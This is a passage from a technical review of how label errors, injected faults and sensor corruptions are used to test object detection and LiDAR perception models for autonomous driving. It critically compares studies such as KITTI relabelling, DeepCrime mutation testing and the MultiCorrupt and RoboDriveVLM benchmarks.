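The total harm from a type of fault also depends on how often it occurs. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compared the original KITTI labels with new ones, counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed. Misaligned boxes amounted to 5.5% of the original number of boxes, missing boxes to 2.4% and boxes with the wrong class to 1.2%. When small and doubtful objects were included, missing boxes rose to 57.4%, but wrong classes only to 2.6%. An experiment with 30% wrong classes therefore uses more than ten times the rate found in KITTI, while 30% missing boxes is within the range found when small and doubtful objects are included. In a driving dataset, missing boxes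 may do more total harm than wrong classes, even if each wrong class does more damage.

### 3D boxes and automatic labels

The errors in these experiments are random, but errors in 3D annotation are often in a consistent direction. A rotating LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. Annotators fit the box to the points where the laser hit the car, but the dataset treats the box as the car's position at a single reference time for the whole scan. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that this mismatch displaced boxes by up to 2.5 metres. For a car 4.5 metres long, a displacement of 1.5 metres along the road reduces the IoU to 0.5.

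The study examined ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. Its method estimates each object's speed and path, shifts the LiDAR points to where they would have been at the reference time, and fits the box to them. The errors lay mostly along the direction of travel and grew with the object's speed, but not with its distance. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in the other two datasets. The corrected boxes contained 17.5% to 30.5% more of the shifted points, but some gain was to be expected because the method is designed to enclose those points. The ten Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest in the dataset, so typical errors are probably smaller.

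To test how such errors affect a benchmark, Justo Miro and colleagues injected random displacements of a similar size into the Argoverse 2 test labels and left the detector VoxelNeXt unchanged. Its AP fell 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than the 2.3 points by which it had led the previous best detector, FSD.

The most worrying feature of the real errors is that they are systematic, which random displacements don't reproduce. If the training labels put fast cars too far forward, the detector learns to put them there too, and test labels with the same bias can raise its score. Random errors lower the score of a good detector.

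Testers can also inject faults into the labels of individual LiDAR points. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every point, and the usual score, mIoU, compares predicted and labelled points class by class. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) injected wrong labels into SemanticKITTI, a LiDAR dataset recorded on the road. Noise of 2% to 5% had a marginal effect on the baseline model, but at 10% its mIoU fell from 58.1% to 33.0%, and at 50% to 10.9%. The thesis and the UBC study both started at 10%, but the sudden drop between 5% and 10% is a reason to test several lower levels first.

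Developers increasingly use software to draw bounding boxes, and its errors depend on what the sensor can detect. A LiDAR laser hits only the near side of a car, and *AmodalBox* (2026) reports that boxes fitted to these partial views tend to have the wrong size. When the software also used an estimate of the object's complete shape, its mAP against human labels rose by 21.1 points on 50 nuScenes scenes. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) found that two existing automatic methods worked best within 20 metres and got much worse further away, where few laser pulses return. It used a drone's view from above to improve the labels, and detectors trained on these labels were competitive with those trained on manual ones.

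Earlier automatic labels were far worse. *PanorAMS* (2022) generated boxes for urban street images automatically. Mask R-CNN reached an mAP50 of 23.3 after training on a cleaned subset, but only 5.9 after training on the noisy version of that subset. A larger dataset doesn't average out errors that recur in the same situations, and training on all the noisy data raised the score only to 9.2.

### When the test labels are wrong

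Most injection experiments keep the test labels clean, or at least unaltered. But errors in ordinary test labels can lower a detector's score for correct detections, as probably happened to Faster R-CNN in the Warwick relabelling study. The score falls most when the detector is most confident about the objects that annotators missed. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a test image, but annotators labelled only eight. If the two unlabelled pedestrians rank last by confidence, its AP is still 1. If they rank first, perhaps because they are close and clearly visible, AP falls to between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on how the benchmark smooths the calculation.

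*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measures the effect by scoring the same detectors on old and new KITTI labels. Two of them, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, are open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a text description. The other three were trained on the original annotations. The scores are mAP50–95 in per cent.

| Detector | Original KITTI labels | New KITTI labels |
|---|---|---|
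| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On KITTI, Grounding DINO went from well behind the trained detectors to well ahead of them, although the paper describes model rankings as largely stable across its four datasets. Some of Grounding DINO's "false" detections were probably real objects that the original annotators had left out. The trained detectors had learned to leave out the same objects, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

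Mistakes don't explain all of the reversal, because the new labels also cover KITTI's "Don't Care" areas. A detector that ignores a car 200 metres away may be following the dataset's rules. But the original scores measure both agreement with those rules and the ability to find road users, and a developer can't separate the two without new labels.

Segmentation benchmarks have the same problem. According to *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025), at least 5.69% of the points in the nuScenes validation set have wrong labels. The study removed such points from training but kept them in the evaluation, so models are penalized for classifying them correctly. The study describes its comparison as fair because all the models trained under the same conditions. That holds only if the wrong labels don't match one model's mistakes more than another's.

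### What mAP leaves out on the road

Even with perfect test labels, mAP would not measure safety. Two detectors that each miss 20 of 200 pedestrians can have the same AP, even if one misses only people more than 60 metres away and the other misses people directly in front of the car. OPD doesn't distinguish them either, because its weights depend on class, not distance. It also leaves out every object that the golden model missed, which probably removes many of the distant and partly hidden ones.

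Like accuracy delta, mAP doesn't distinguish brief mistakes from lasting ones. A detector that overlooks 20 different pedestrians for one frame each has the same number of misses as one that overlooks a single pedestrian for 20 frames in a row (two seconds at ten frames per second).

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) score how critical each object is, based on how it moves relative to the others. Chan and colleagues mention this alternative but didn't adopt it because it requires recorded sequences, and most detection datasets consist of single images. KITTI, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 do contain sequences with distances, so an injection study on them could report how many pedestrians within braking distance the faulty model misses, and for how many consecutive frames.

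## Whether injected faults behave like real ones

An injection experiment uses an artificial fault in place of a real one. A researcher who deletes a tenth of the pedestrian boxes wants to learn what happens when annotators overlook pedestrians. A developer whose test set kills a mutant hopes it would also expose an annotator's mistake. Both assume that a model with the artificial fault fails on much the same inputs as a model with the real one.

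### The coupling effect

This assumption is a version of the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which reveal simple errors also reveal more complex ones. The braking program shows why this is plausible, since the test that killed its mutant, with a clear road and a moving car, would also expose a program whose programmer forgot to check for obstacles.

In ordinary software, the evidence supports the assumption that injected faults behave like real ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs. Machine learning has far fewer documented faults to check against. In one survey they cite, only about 3% of the deep learning faults described on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible.

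Randomness in training also makes the check harder, because an image may kill a mutant in one training run but not in the next. Researchers therefore train the original model and the mutant several times and calculate the probability that each test input kills the mutant.

They pair each trained copy of the mutant with a trained copy of the original. For pair *i* and test input *t*, *K*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the original classifies the input correctly and the mutant gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With *n* pairs, the killing probability is the average:

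KP(*t*) = (*K*₁(*t*) + … + *K*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

An image that exposes the mutant in two of five pairs has a killing probability of 0.4. The same calculation works for a model with a real fault, with the developers' repaired version as the original. Researchers can then compare the probabilities for the mutant and the real fault on each input.

### Coupling strength and behavioural similarity

Ahmed and colleagues use two measures for this comparison. If *m*(*t*) and *f*(*t*) are the killing probabilities of an input for the mutant and the real fault, then

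coupling strength = Σ min(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*)) ÷ Σ *m*(*t*)

behavioural similarity = Σ min(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*)) ÷ Σ max(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*))

where the sums run over all test inputs. Both measures range from 0 to 1. A made-up test set of three images shows how they differ.

| Image | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
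| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and the behavioural similarity is 1.0/2.2, or 0.45. Most of the difference comes from image C, which exposes the real fault in four of five trainings but never exposes the mutant. Image C doesn't affect coupling strength, which measures only whether the inputs that kill the mutant also reveal the fault.

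Coupling strength therefore suits a developer who uses mutants to choose test images. Similarity matters more to a researcher who uses the mutant to predict the harm from a real fault, because the mutant's results don't show that the model will fail on image C.

A severe fault can also make almost any mutant look well coupled. If the real fault always made the model fail on all three images, the same mutant's coupling strength would rise to 1.4/1.4, or 1, but its similarity would be 1.4/3, or 0.47, almost the same as before.

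### A comparison with 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues started with 221 documented faults from four public collections and kept the 86 that they could run and that suited their tools. For each fault, they trained the faulty model, the repaired model and the mutants of the repaired model five times. They used DeepCrime, whose 24 operators alter the data or the training program, to create mutants before training. They also used eight operators from DeepMutation++, which directly changes networks that have already been trained. It can add noise to weights or shuffle them; block, invert or swap neurons; and remove, add or duplicate layers.

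They ran DeepMutation++ twice, once with its default settings and once with settings that ranged up to altering every weight or neuron. For each fault, they compared DeepCrime's median mutant with the median mutant from each DeepMutation++ run. The table shows how often DeepCrime came first.

| Collection | Origin of the faults | Faults | DeepCrime first on coupling | DeepCrime first on similarity |
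|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | | 86 | 56 | 64 |

These counts are slightly biased towards DeepCrime because Ahmed and colleagues resolved ties in its favour. They justify this by noting that DeepCrime more often produced exceptionally realistic mutants. But it also produced far more mutants, a median of 153 per fault, compared with 30 and 16 in the two DeepMutation++ runs. With that many more attempts, its best mutant would usually be more realistic even if the tools were equally good.

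DeepCrime's advantage on both measures was also significant in a paired test of the medians (p < 0.001), which doesn't depend on the rule for ties. The advantage is therefore probably real, but the timing of the mutation may not be its only cause, because the tools also filter mutants differently. DeepCrime discards mutants that are undetectable or too easy to detect, whereas DeepMutation++ discards only those below a quality threshold.

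Even DeepCrime's typical values are modest. Most of its operators had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Inputs that kill a DeepCrime mutant therefore often reveal the real fault too, but many inputs expose only one of the two.

The coupling effect is supposed to extend from simple errors to complex ones, and the collections allow a rough check of this. Faults in DeepFD and DeepLocalize often combine several mistakes, while those in CleanML and defect4ML are mostly single. DeepCrime, which introduces one mistake at a time, came first on coupling for 23 of the 43 faults in the collections with combined mistakes and 33 of the 43 in the others. But on similarity it came first slightly more often in the collections with combined mistakes (33 faults against 31). These counts show only which tool did better, so testing the coupling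 effect itself would require comparing single and combined faults in the same models.

Some faults allowed no useful comparison. One network had only 20 training examples, and every DeepCrime mutant of it reached perfect accuracy, so both measures were close to zero. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking before an experiment that the chosen score can register a change. In some cases, they could detect a difference only by switching from accuracy to loss, which also reflects how confident the network is.

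### Results for data faults

CleanML is the only one of the four collections made up of data faults. Its datasets are tables, not driving images, and have problems such as missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistent entries. Traffic signs appear elsewhere in the benchmark, but only with faults in the training program.

Both measures were lower for CleanML than for the program faults, and similarity stayed below 0.4. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that current operators can't fully reproduce the way data faults arise. This is plausible, because DeepCrime has no operator that deletes single values or makes entries inconsistent. Only five of its 24 operators alter data, and the medians for CleanML also include other mutants, such as those with a different loss function. The low values therefore don't show how realistic a data operator is when it matches the kind of fault being studied.

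The repaired versions may also contain errors. CleanML offers several cleaning methods for each dataset but no definitive correct version, so the researchers chose the cleaned version that gave the best performance. Some of its advantage may have been due to chance.

The small number of trainings can also lower the calculated similarity and coupling strength. Suppose a mutant and a real fault behave identically, and every affected test input has a true killing probability of 0.2 for both. Their similarity should be 1, but estimates from five trainings vary. An input might have a value of 0 for the mutant and 0.4 for the fault, which adds nothing to the sum of smaller values and 0.4 to the sum of larger ones. If the trainings are independent, the calculated similarity will be about 0.36 and the coupling strength about 0.52. Even with 20 trainings, the similarity would be only about 0.6. If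 the errors in CleanML had mild effects, a similarity below 0.4 could come largely from random variation.

Difficult inputs raise the values instead. Some images are so ambiguous that a network classifies them correctly in only half of its training runs. Even without a fault, the first trained copy would be right and the second wrong in a quarter of the pairs. The mutant and the faulty model would then appear to share failures that neither fault caused. Comparing the original with a second set of fault-free copies would measure this effect, but the study did not include this comparison.

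The amounts of damage also differ, because DeepCrime searches for settings that its statistical test can detect and doesn't match them to the error rate in the real dataset. The comparison therefore can't show whether 10% injected label errors do as much harm as 10% natural ones, an assumption that the experiments on traffic signs and object detectors rely on.

The Warwick relabelling of KITTI MoSeg would allow a closer test for driving, with the original labels as the faulty version and the full relabelling as the repaired one. A researcher could delete boxes at random from the full set until it was missing as many vehicles as the original, train a detector several times on each version, and compare which vehicles it missed. Repeating the experiment with deletions concentrated on distant and partly hidden vehicles would show whether clustered faults are more realistic than random ones.

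### Is this still mutation testing?

Panichella and Liem dispute an assumption behind the comparison with real faults, that the coupling effect has a clear meaning for learned models. They regard the training data as a test suite, so they classify changes to it as test amplification. In their view, only mutation after training clearly follows the classical procedure, because it changes the finished program and leaves the tests alone. But they consider many of the resulting mutants unrealistic, since a training framework wouldn't suddenly duplicate a layer or switch to another activation function.

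Classical mutation testing theory assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. For a learned model, an optimisation routine does part of the programming, and "nearly correct" is hard to define. Developers avoid a perfect fit to the training data because it suggests that the model has memorised the data. Even a perfect score on the test set doesn't prove that the model behaves as people intended.

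Panichella and Liem also point out that nobody has defined what counts as a small error. Retraining on the same data can change the weights and outputs without any mutation, while a mutation that adds noise to a few pixels may have no noticeable effect.

Users of data mutation can answer much of this by stating that the held-out images are the tests and that the training program and data together are the source of the model. This also separates the system under test from the tests, as Panichella and Liem ask researchers to do.

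DeepCrime searches for the weakest detectable mutant, which gives a practical definition of a small error. The amount of damage in that mutant depends on the model and the test set, so it can't serve as a universal unit, but it does distinguish a mutation's effect from the variation caused by ordinary retraining.

Researchers can measure the coupling effect rather than assume it. When Ahmed and colleagues did so, mutants made after training, which best fit the classical definition, were less realistic than the others. A researcher who studies only robustness can also call the work fault injection instead of mutation testing. The results would be the same, but the injected faults would still need to resemble real ones.

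These replies don't answer one objection from Panichella and Liem, who observe that most data operators imitate mechanical processing errors, while the more interesting mistakes occur when people decide which data to collect. If a company never records in snow, the fault can't be expressed as an error rate, and the held-out test set probably lacks snow too. Panichella and Liem recommend higher-level acceptance tests for such problems. For a car, these could be trials in the conditions its users will encounter.

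Panichella and Liem also note that developers often replace a model instead of editing it. A test set that kills the mutants of one detector may miss those of its successor, so a carmaker would have to repeat the analysis with each new design. Panichella and Liem suggest that black-box tests, which don't depend on a model's internal structure, may then be more sensible.

### Making mutants without so much retraining

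Repeating the analysis takes a long time because the more realistic mutants need retraining. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a case in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours for one small network that reads handwritten digits. Several groups have tried to reduce the time needed, and each method preserves something different.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, try to make mutation after training more reliable. When they applied DeepMutation++'s neuron-inversion operator twice to the same digit-recognition network, the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. Their tool, MuFF, makes gentler changes by multiplying selected weights by 1 − λ, which shrinks them without changing their sign. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.45. MuFF searches for a λ just large enough to have a detectable effect.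 At each step, it produces more copies of the mutant until the estimate of the mutant's average score is stable.

The table shows the time Kim and colleagues needed to generate one mutant.

| Task | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Speaker recognition | 19 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| Gaze direction | 14 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 6.2 hours |
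| Steering angle | 44 seconds | 12 minutes | 11 hours |

On average, MuFF was about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, ranging from 6 times for the digits to 132 times for gaze direction. It was about 15 times slower than DeepMutation++, which doesn't check whether its mutants are stable.

Kim and colleagues judged the mutants by their sensitivity, the fraction of the mutation score that is lost when a weak test set replaces a strong one. Averaged over the four tasks, sensitivity was 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. Ahmed and colleagues describe MuFF's sensitivity as slightly lower than DeepCrime's, which doesn't match these figures. On the steering task, DeepCrime's label changes and overlapping classes both had a sensitivity of 0%, so these data faults did not distinguish the strong test set from the weak one.

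MuFF's high sensitivity makes it useful for comparing test sets, but it isn't evidence that its mutants behave like real faults. Kim and colleagues also found that patterns of neuron activity in MuFF's mutants differed clearly from those in DeepCrime's. They present this as a sign of diversity, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants to imitate a labelling error, because DeepCrime's operators come from reported faults and MuFF's do not. Ahmed and colleagues left MuFF out of their comparison with real faults, so its realism remains unknown.

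Selective mutation keeps the retraining but makes fewer mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski score each mutant for realism with the formula for behavioural similarity, and for resistance with

resistance = (1 − *S*)(1 − *C*)

Here *S* is the mutant's average killing probability over all test inputs. *C* is high if the inputs that kill the mutant also kill many others. For the mutant in the three-image example, *S* is 1.4/3, or 0.47. If image A has an average killing probability of 0.5 over all mutants and image B one of 0.25, *C* is (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25)/1.4, or 0.43. The resistance is then 0.53 × 0.57, or 0.30. Mutants with high resistance are useful because killing them requires specific tests.

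Ahmed and Makedonski grouped DeepCrime's settings into 123 families, such as removing 5% to 15% of the data, and tried them on 62 of the 86 faults. They kept a family if at least a quarter of its mutants reached the median for both resistance and realism, which left 51 families. This rule is lenient, because about a quarter of all mutants would reach both medians by chance if the two qualities were unrelated.

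On the remaining 24 faults, these families produced 2,194 mutants instead of 4,939, a reduction of 55.6%. Each mutant is trained five times, so this saves almost 14,000 training runs but still requires about 11,000. The median resistance and realism barely changed, and the share of mutants that were high on both rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

Because the total fell so much, the number of these good mutants also fell, from about 1,090 to 580. A random selection of the same size would have kept about 485, so the rule does better than chance, but it discards almost half of the mutants it is meant to find. Ahmed and Makedonski acknowledge that selection may also remove rare mutants that reveal weaknesses in unusual situations, which often matter most for a car.

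The evidence for the selected data operators is weaker still. The rule keeps label changes of up to 30% and of 50% to 90%, but drops those in between. A 40% error rate is not obviously less realistic than a 60% one, so the gap may well be due to chance. All 24 faults in the final check came from training programs, so the check didn't test whether these ranges suit data faults.

In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present Mure, a tool that runs mutants faster without discarding any. If a mutant changes layer 16 of a 20-layer network, its first 15 layers give the same outputs as the original network's. Mure calculates these outputs once, stores them and feeds them into layer 16 of each such mutant. The researchers prove that this leaves the mutation score unchanged.

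Across 15 networks, Mure reduced computation by an average of 44.5%. Two competing methods reduced it by 63.6% and 89.0% but introduced errors into the score. Mure's reduction shrinks as the mutants alter more neurons, because fewer layers remain unchanged, but it was still more than 20% with 5% of the neurons altered.

Ghanbari and colleagues tested Mure only on mutants of finished models. It would usually not help with data mutation, because retraining on faulty data normally changes the weights in every layer, so the golden and faulty models have no calculations in common. Reusing shared calculations could help when developers adapt a pretrained network and keep its early layers fixed. Both models would then share those layers, and a researcher could store the layers' outputs for use in both training and testing. But such an experiment would measure only the harm to the later layers, so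 it could underestimate the effect on a detector that developers retrain completely.

*TensorMutation* points out that existing ways to reduce the computation needed for mutation testing don't reduce the computation needed for each retraining. It proposes replacing retraining with a graph neural network, a model that processes connected structures such as the neurons of another network. Before using a mutant produced this way in place of a data fault, a researcher would need to compare its killing probabilities with those of a model retrained on the faulty data.

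## Tests on altered camera and LiDAR recordings

Testers can simulate fog or a dirty lens without retraining the model. They alter the images or point clouds in a labelled recording with a formula, then compare the trained model's score on the altered recording with its score on the original. The labels normally stay the same. Each alteration is called a perturbation, or a corruption in many benchmarks, and its severity level sets its strength.

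### How the perturbations work

Noise operators change pixels independently. Gaussian noise adds a small random value to every pixel, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, while impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Blur operators replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, taken over a disc to imitate an out-of-focus lens or along a line to imitate motion. Rain operators draw streaks across the image, and glare operators spread light from the brightest spots.

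Fog is harder to imitate because it hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard physical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance *d* is

*t* = exp(−*a* · *d*)

where *a* measures the density of the fog. The new value of a pixel is *t* times its clear value plus (1 − *t*) times the brightness of the fog. With *a* = 0.02 per metre, *t* is 82% at 10 metres and 37% at 50 metres. If a dark car has a brightness of 50 and the fog 200, the car appears at 77 from 10 metres away and at 145 from 50 metres, where it is much harder to distinguish from the fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a paper on a synthetic fog dataset, equates this density with a visibility of about 150 metres, the distance from which only 5% of the light arrives.

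A simple LiDAR operator uses the same formula as the probability of keeping each point. At distance *d* this is exp(−*a* · *d*), so with *a* = 0.02 about 82% of the points at 10 metres remain, and 37% of those at 50 metres. This is optimistic, because a laser pulse has to cross the fog twice. The fraction of its energy left after the round trip is exp(−2*a* · *d*), or 67% at 10 metres and 14% at 50 metres. But the sensor may still register a weakened echo from a reflective number plate while missing one from a dark coat. More physically realistic simulators therefore calculate the strength of each echo and add false points where droplets scatter light back to the sensor.

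*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for ten perturbations of nuScenes recordings, which come from six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. The table lists seven of the ten perturbations.

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility in fog | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| LiDAR points removed at random | 70% | 80% | 90% |
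| LiDAR beams left | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Chance of a missing camera image | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of a frozen frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rotation between LiDAR and cameras | 1° in 20% of the data | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |

The last two rows simulate misalignment between the sensors. With a frozen frame, one sensor repeats its previous reading while the other delivers a new one. A rotation of 3° shifts LiDAR points at 50 metres by 2.6 metres relative to the image, more than the width of a car.

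Benchmarks have no common scale for severity, so a result at "level 2" means little without the underlying setting. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) adds 0.1% extra points for "light" noise and 50% for "heavy" noise. It also counts a reduction to 32 beams as a perturbation, although unaltered nuScenes scans have no more than 32.

### From ImageNet-C to driving benchmarks

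The method became standard through Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels each, which gave 75 altered versions known as ImageNet-C. To make easy and hard perturbations comparable, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For perturbation *c*, with error rates *E* at the five levels *s*,

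corruption error = Σ *E*(model, *c*, *s*) ÷ Σ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*)

The mean corruption error is the mean over all 15 corruption types. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But it also made fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so a second measure subtracts each model's clean error first. If fog raises one model's error from 10% to 40% and another's from 30% to 45%, the first model still makes fewer errors in fog, but its error rises by twice as much. On this relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

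They also asked researchers not to train models on the 15 perturbations, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles perturbations it has never seen. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same perturbations and rule to object detectors.

Photographic damage covers only part of what can go wrong in a car. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, designed 27 perturbations for cameras and LiDAR, and their public code bears the name 3D-Corruptions-AD. The perturbations fall into five groups:

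- **Weather (4):** snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, which adds heavy noise to LiDAR points in the direction of the sun
- **Sensor (10):** noise, missing points, a restricted field of view, and interference from other LiDARs
- **Motion (3):** blur, fast-moving objects, and errors in the software that corrects a scan for the car's own movement
- **Object (8):** changes to the points on a single object, or to its shape or orientation
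- **Alignment (2):** a shift in position or time between LiDAR and camera

Dong and colleagues applied 27 types of perturbation at five levels each (135 variants) to the validation sets of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, leaving out three types that KITTI's data don't support. They averaged a detector's precision over all types and levels to get AP_cor, and calculated the relative loss as (AP_clean − AP_cor)/AP_clean, where AP_clean is the detector's precision on the unaltered data.

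Among 24 detectors, those that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to image damage, and those that combined cameras with LiDAR were more robust. AP_cor can't establish this difference because LiDAR-only detectors aren't tested on the camera perturbations, so Dong and colleagues compared the sensor types one perturbation at a time. They also found that motion perturbations did the most harm, but that ranking depends on the severities they chose, since level 3 blur isn't calibrated to match level 3 snow. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) still evaluates on the benchmark's versions of KITTI and nuScenes.

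Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras. They scored each detector with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, speed and other properties. The columns after the first give the share of its clean score that each detector kept, averaged over three levels.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Fog | Darkness | Fewer points | Fewer beams | Rotation | All ten types |
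|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.90 | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.786 | 0.809 | 0.865 |
| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 0.767 | 0.963 | 0.879 | 0.689 | 0.714 | 0.834 |
| BEVFusion | 71.44 | 0.752 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.830 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 0.754 | 0.988 | 0.851 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.824 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 0.583 | 0.929 | 0.882 | 0.655 | 0.731 | 0.795 |

SparseFusion scored slightly higher than CMT on clean data, but on perturbed data CMT averaged about 63 points and SparseFusion 61. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute several weaknesses to the models' designs. TransFusion takes its first guesses at object locations from the LiDAR alone, so it loses little in darkness but a lot when beams are missing. DeepInteraction mixes data from the two sensors early and with equal weight, so damage to either sensor's data affects the combined data.

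All five detectors performed worse with missing beams than with randomly missing points, even though the beam settings removed less data on average (about 71% versus 80%, assuming every beam returns the same number of points). Random removal thins out a pedestrian's outline but usually leaves part of it. A missing beam leaves a horizontal gap, and the remaining beams can miss a distant pedestrian entirely.

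### Driving video and vision-language models

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, May 2026) applies the ImageNet-C approach to video from a moving car. The dataset starts with ten clean clips, seven from daytime and three from night, that an action camera recorded behind a windscreen in Michigan on two days in April. Aher altered each clip with 12 degradations, including rain, glare, a partly blocked lens and underexposure, at five severities, which makes 600 altered clips. Every altered frame corresponds pixel for pixel to a clean one, so a tester can run a model on both and attribute any difference in output to the degradation.

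The 600 clips, each 4.3 seconds long, are much less varied than 600 separate recordings would be, because they all derive from about 43 seconds of driving. They also have no object boxes, so a tester can see whether a detector's output changes but can't score it against a label.

The clips have a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1. Aher trained a baseline network to estimate this value from the images, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the assigned values (*r* = 0.34). The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16). The assigned values are calculated from the severity setting, so they would always fall as severity rises, even if the damage were invisible. Aher reports this fall as confirmation of the measure, but evidence for the measure would have to show that low values coincide with worse detection.

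*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests planning instead of detection, using driving systems built on vision-language models. These models take images and text and output text, in this case the car's path over the next three seconds. The benchmark adds darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur to nuScenes recordings, at three levels each. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would hit something. The first two systems in the table don't use language.

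| System | Clean | Darkness | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

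Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven systems withstand sensor damage better, because their collision rates rise less relative to clean data. That comparison leaves out how high the rates are on clean data. OpenEMMA's rate barely changes, but on clean recordings it is already higher than VAD's rate in darkness or fog. VAD also has fewer collisions than DriveVLM in darkness and fog, but more in snow and motion blur. RoboDriveVLM's advantage over the other systems is clearer, although its developers ran the comparison and had to rebuild DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions.

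The collision counts are small. The benchmark has 64,559 cases across 11 perturbations, which works out to 5,869 frames each (the paper gives 5,689), so collision rates of 0.14% and 0.17% are about eight and ten frames. The adapted version also had an advantage, because it adjusted its weights on 32 unlabelled samples from the test data before the test began.

The other five perturbations alter the text instructions, and some did more harm than any weather condition. When Liao and colleagues deleted words to imitate lost data packets, the collision rate of RoboDriveVLM with all sensors rose from 0.14% to 0.63%. When they added ambiguous conversation from inside the car, OpenEMMA failed to produce a usable path in 2,919 cases, about half the total. An ordinary collision rate excludes such cases. Liao and colleagues add a penalty for them, but it is mild, multiplying the score by only 1.5 when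 a system gives no answer half the time.

### When training and test use the same perturbations

Developers can try to fix a weakness by adding perturbed data to the training set. Han, Shen and colleagues did this in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They paired each clean training scan with one altered copy, using six perturbations: fewer points, extra points, Gaussian noise, background noise, rain and snow. They then sorted the scans so that training began with those whose detections changed least, and made the detector smaller to save time and memory. The validation scans received the same six perturbations, again at level 4 of 5. The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI.

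| Detector | Clean scans | Perturbed scans |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.65 | 61.03 |
| PointRCNN, plain retraining on both kinds of scan | 80.01 | 64.73 |
| PointRCNN, full method | 80.04 | 64.35 |
| SECOND, original | 81.61 | 62.17 |
| SECOND, plain retraining on both kinds of scan | 78.02 | 67.84 |
| SECOND, full method | 79.05 | 67.10 |

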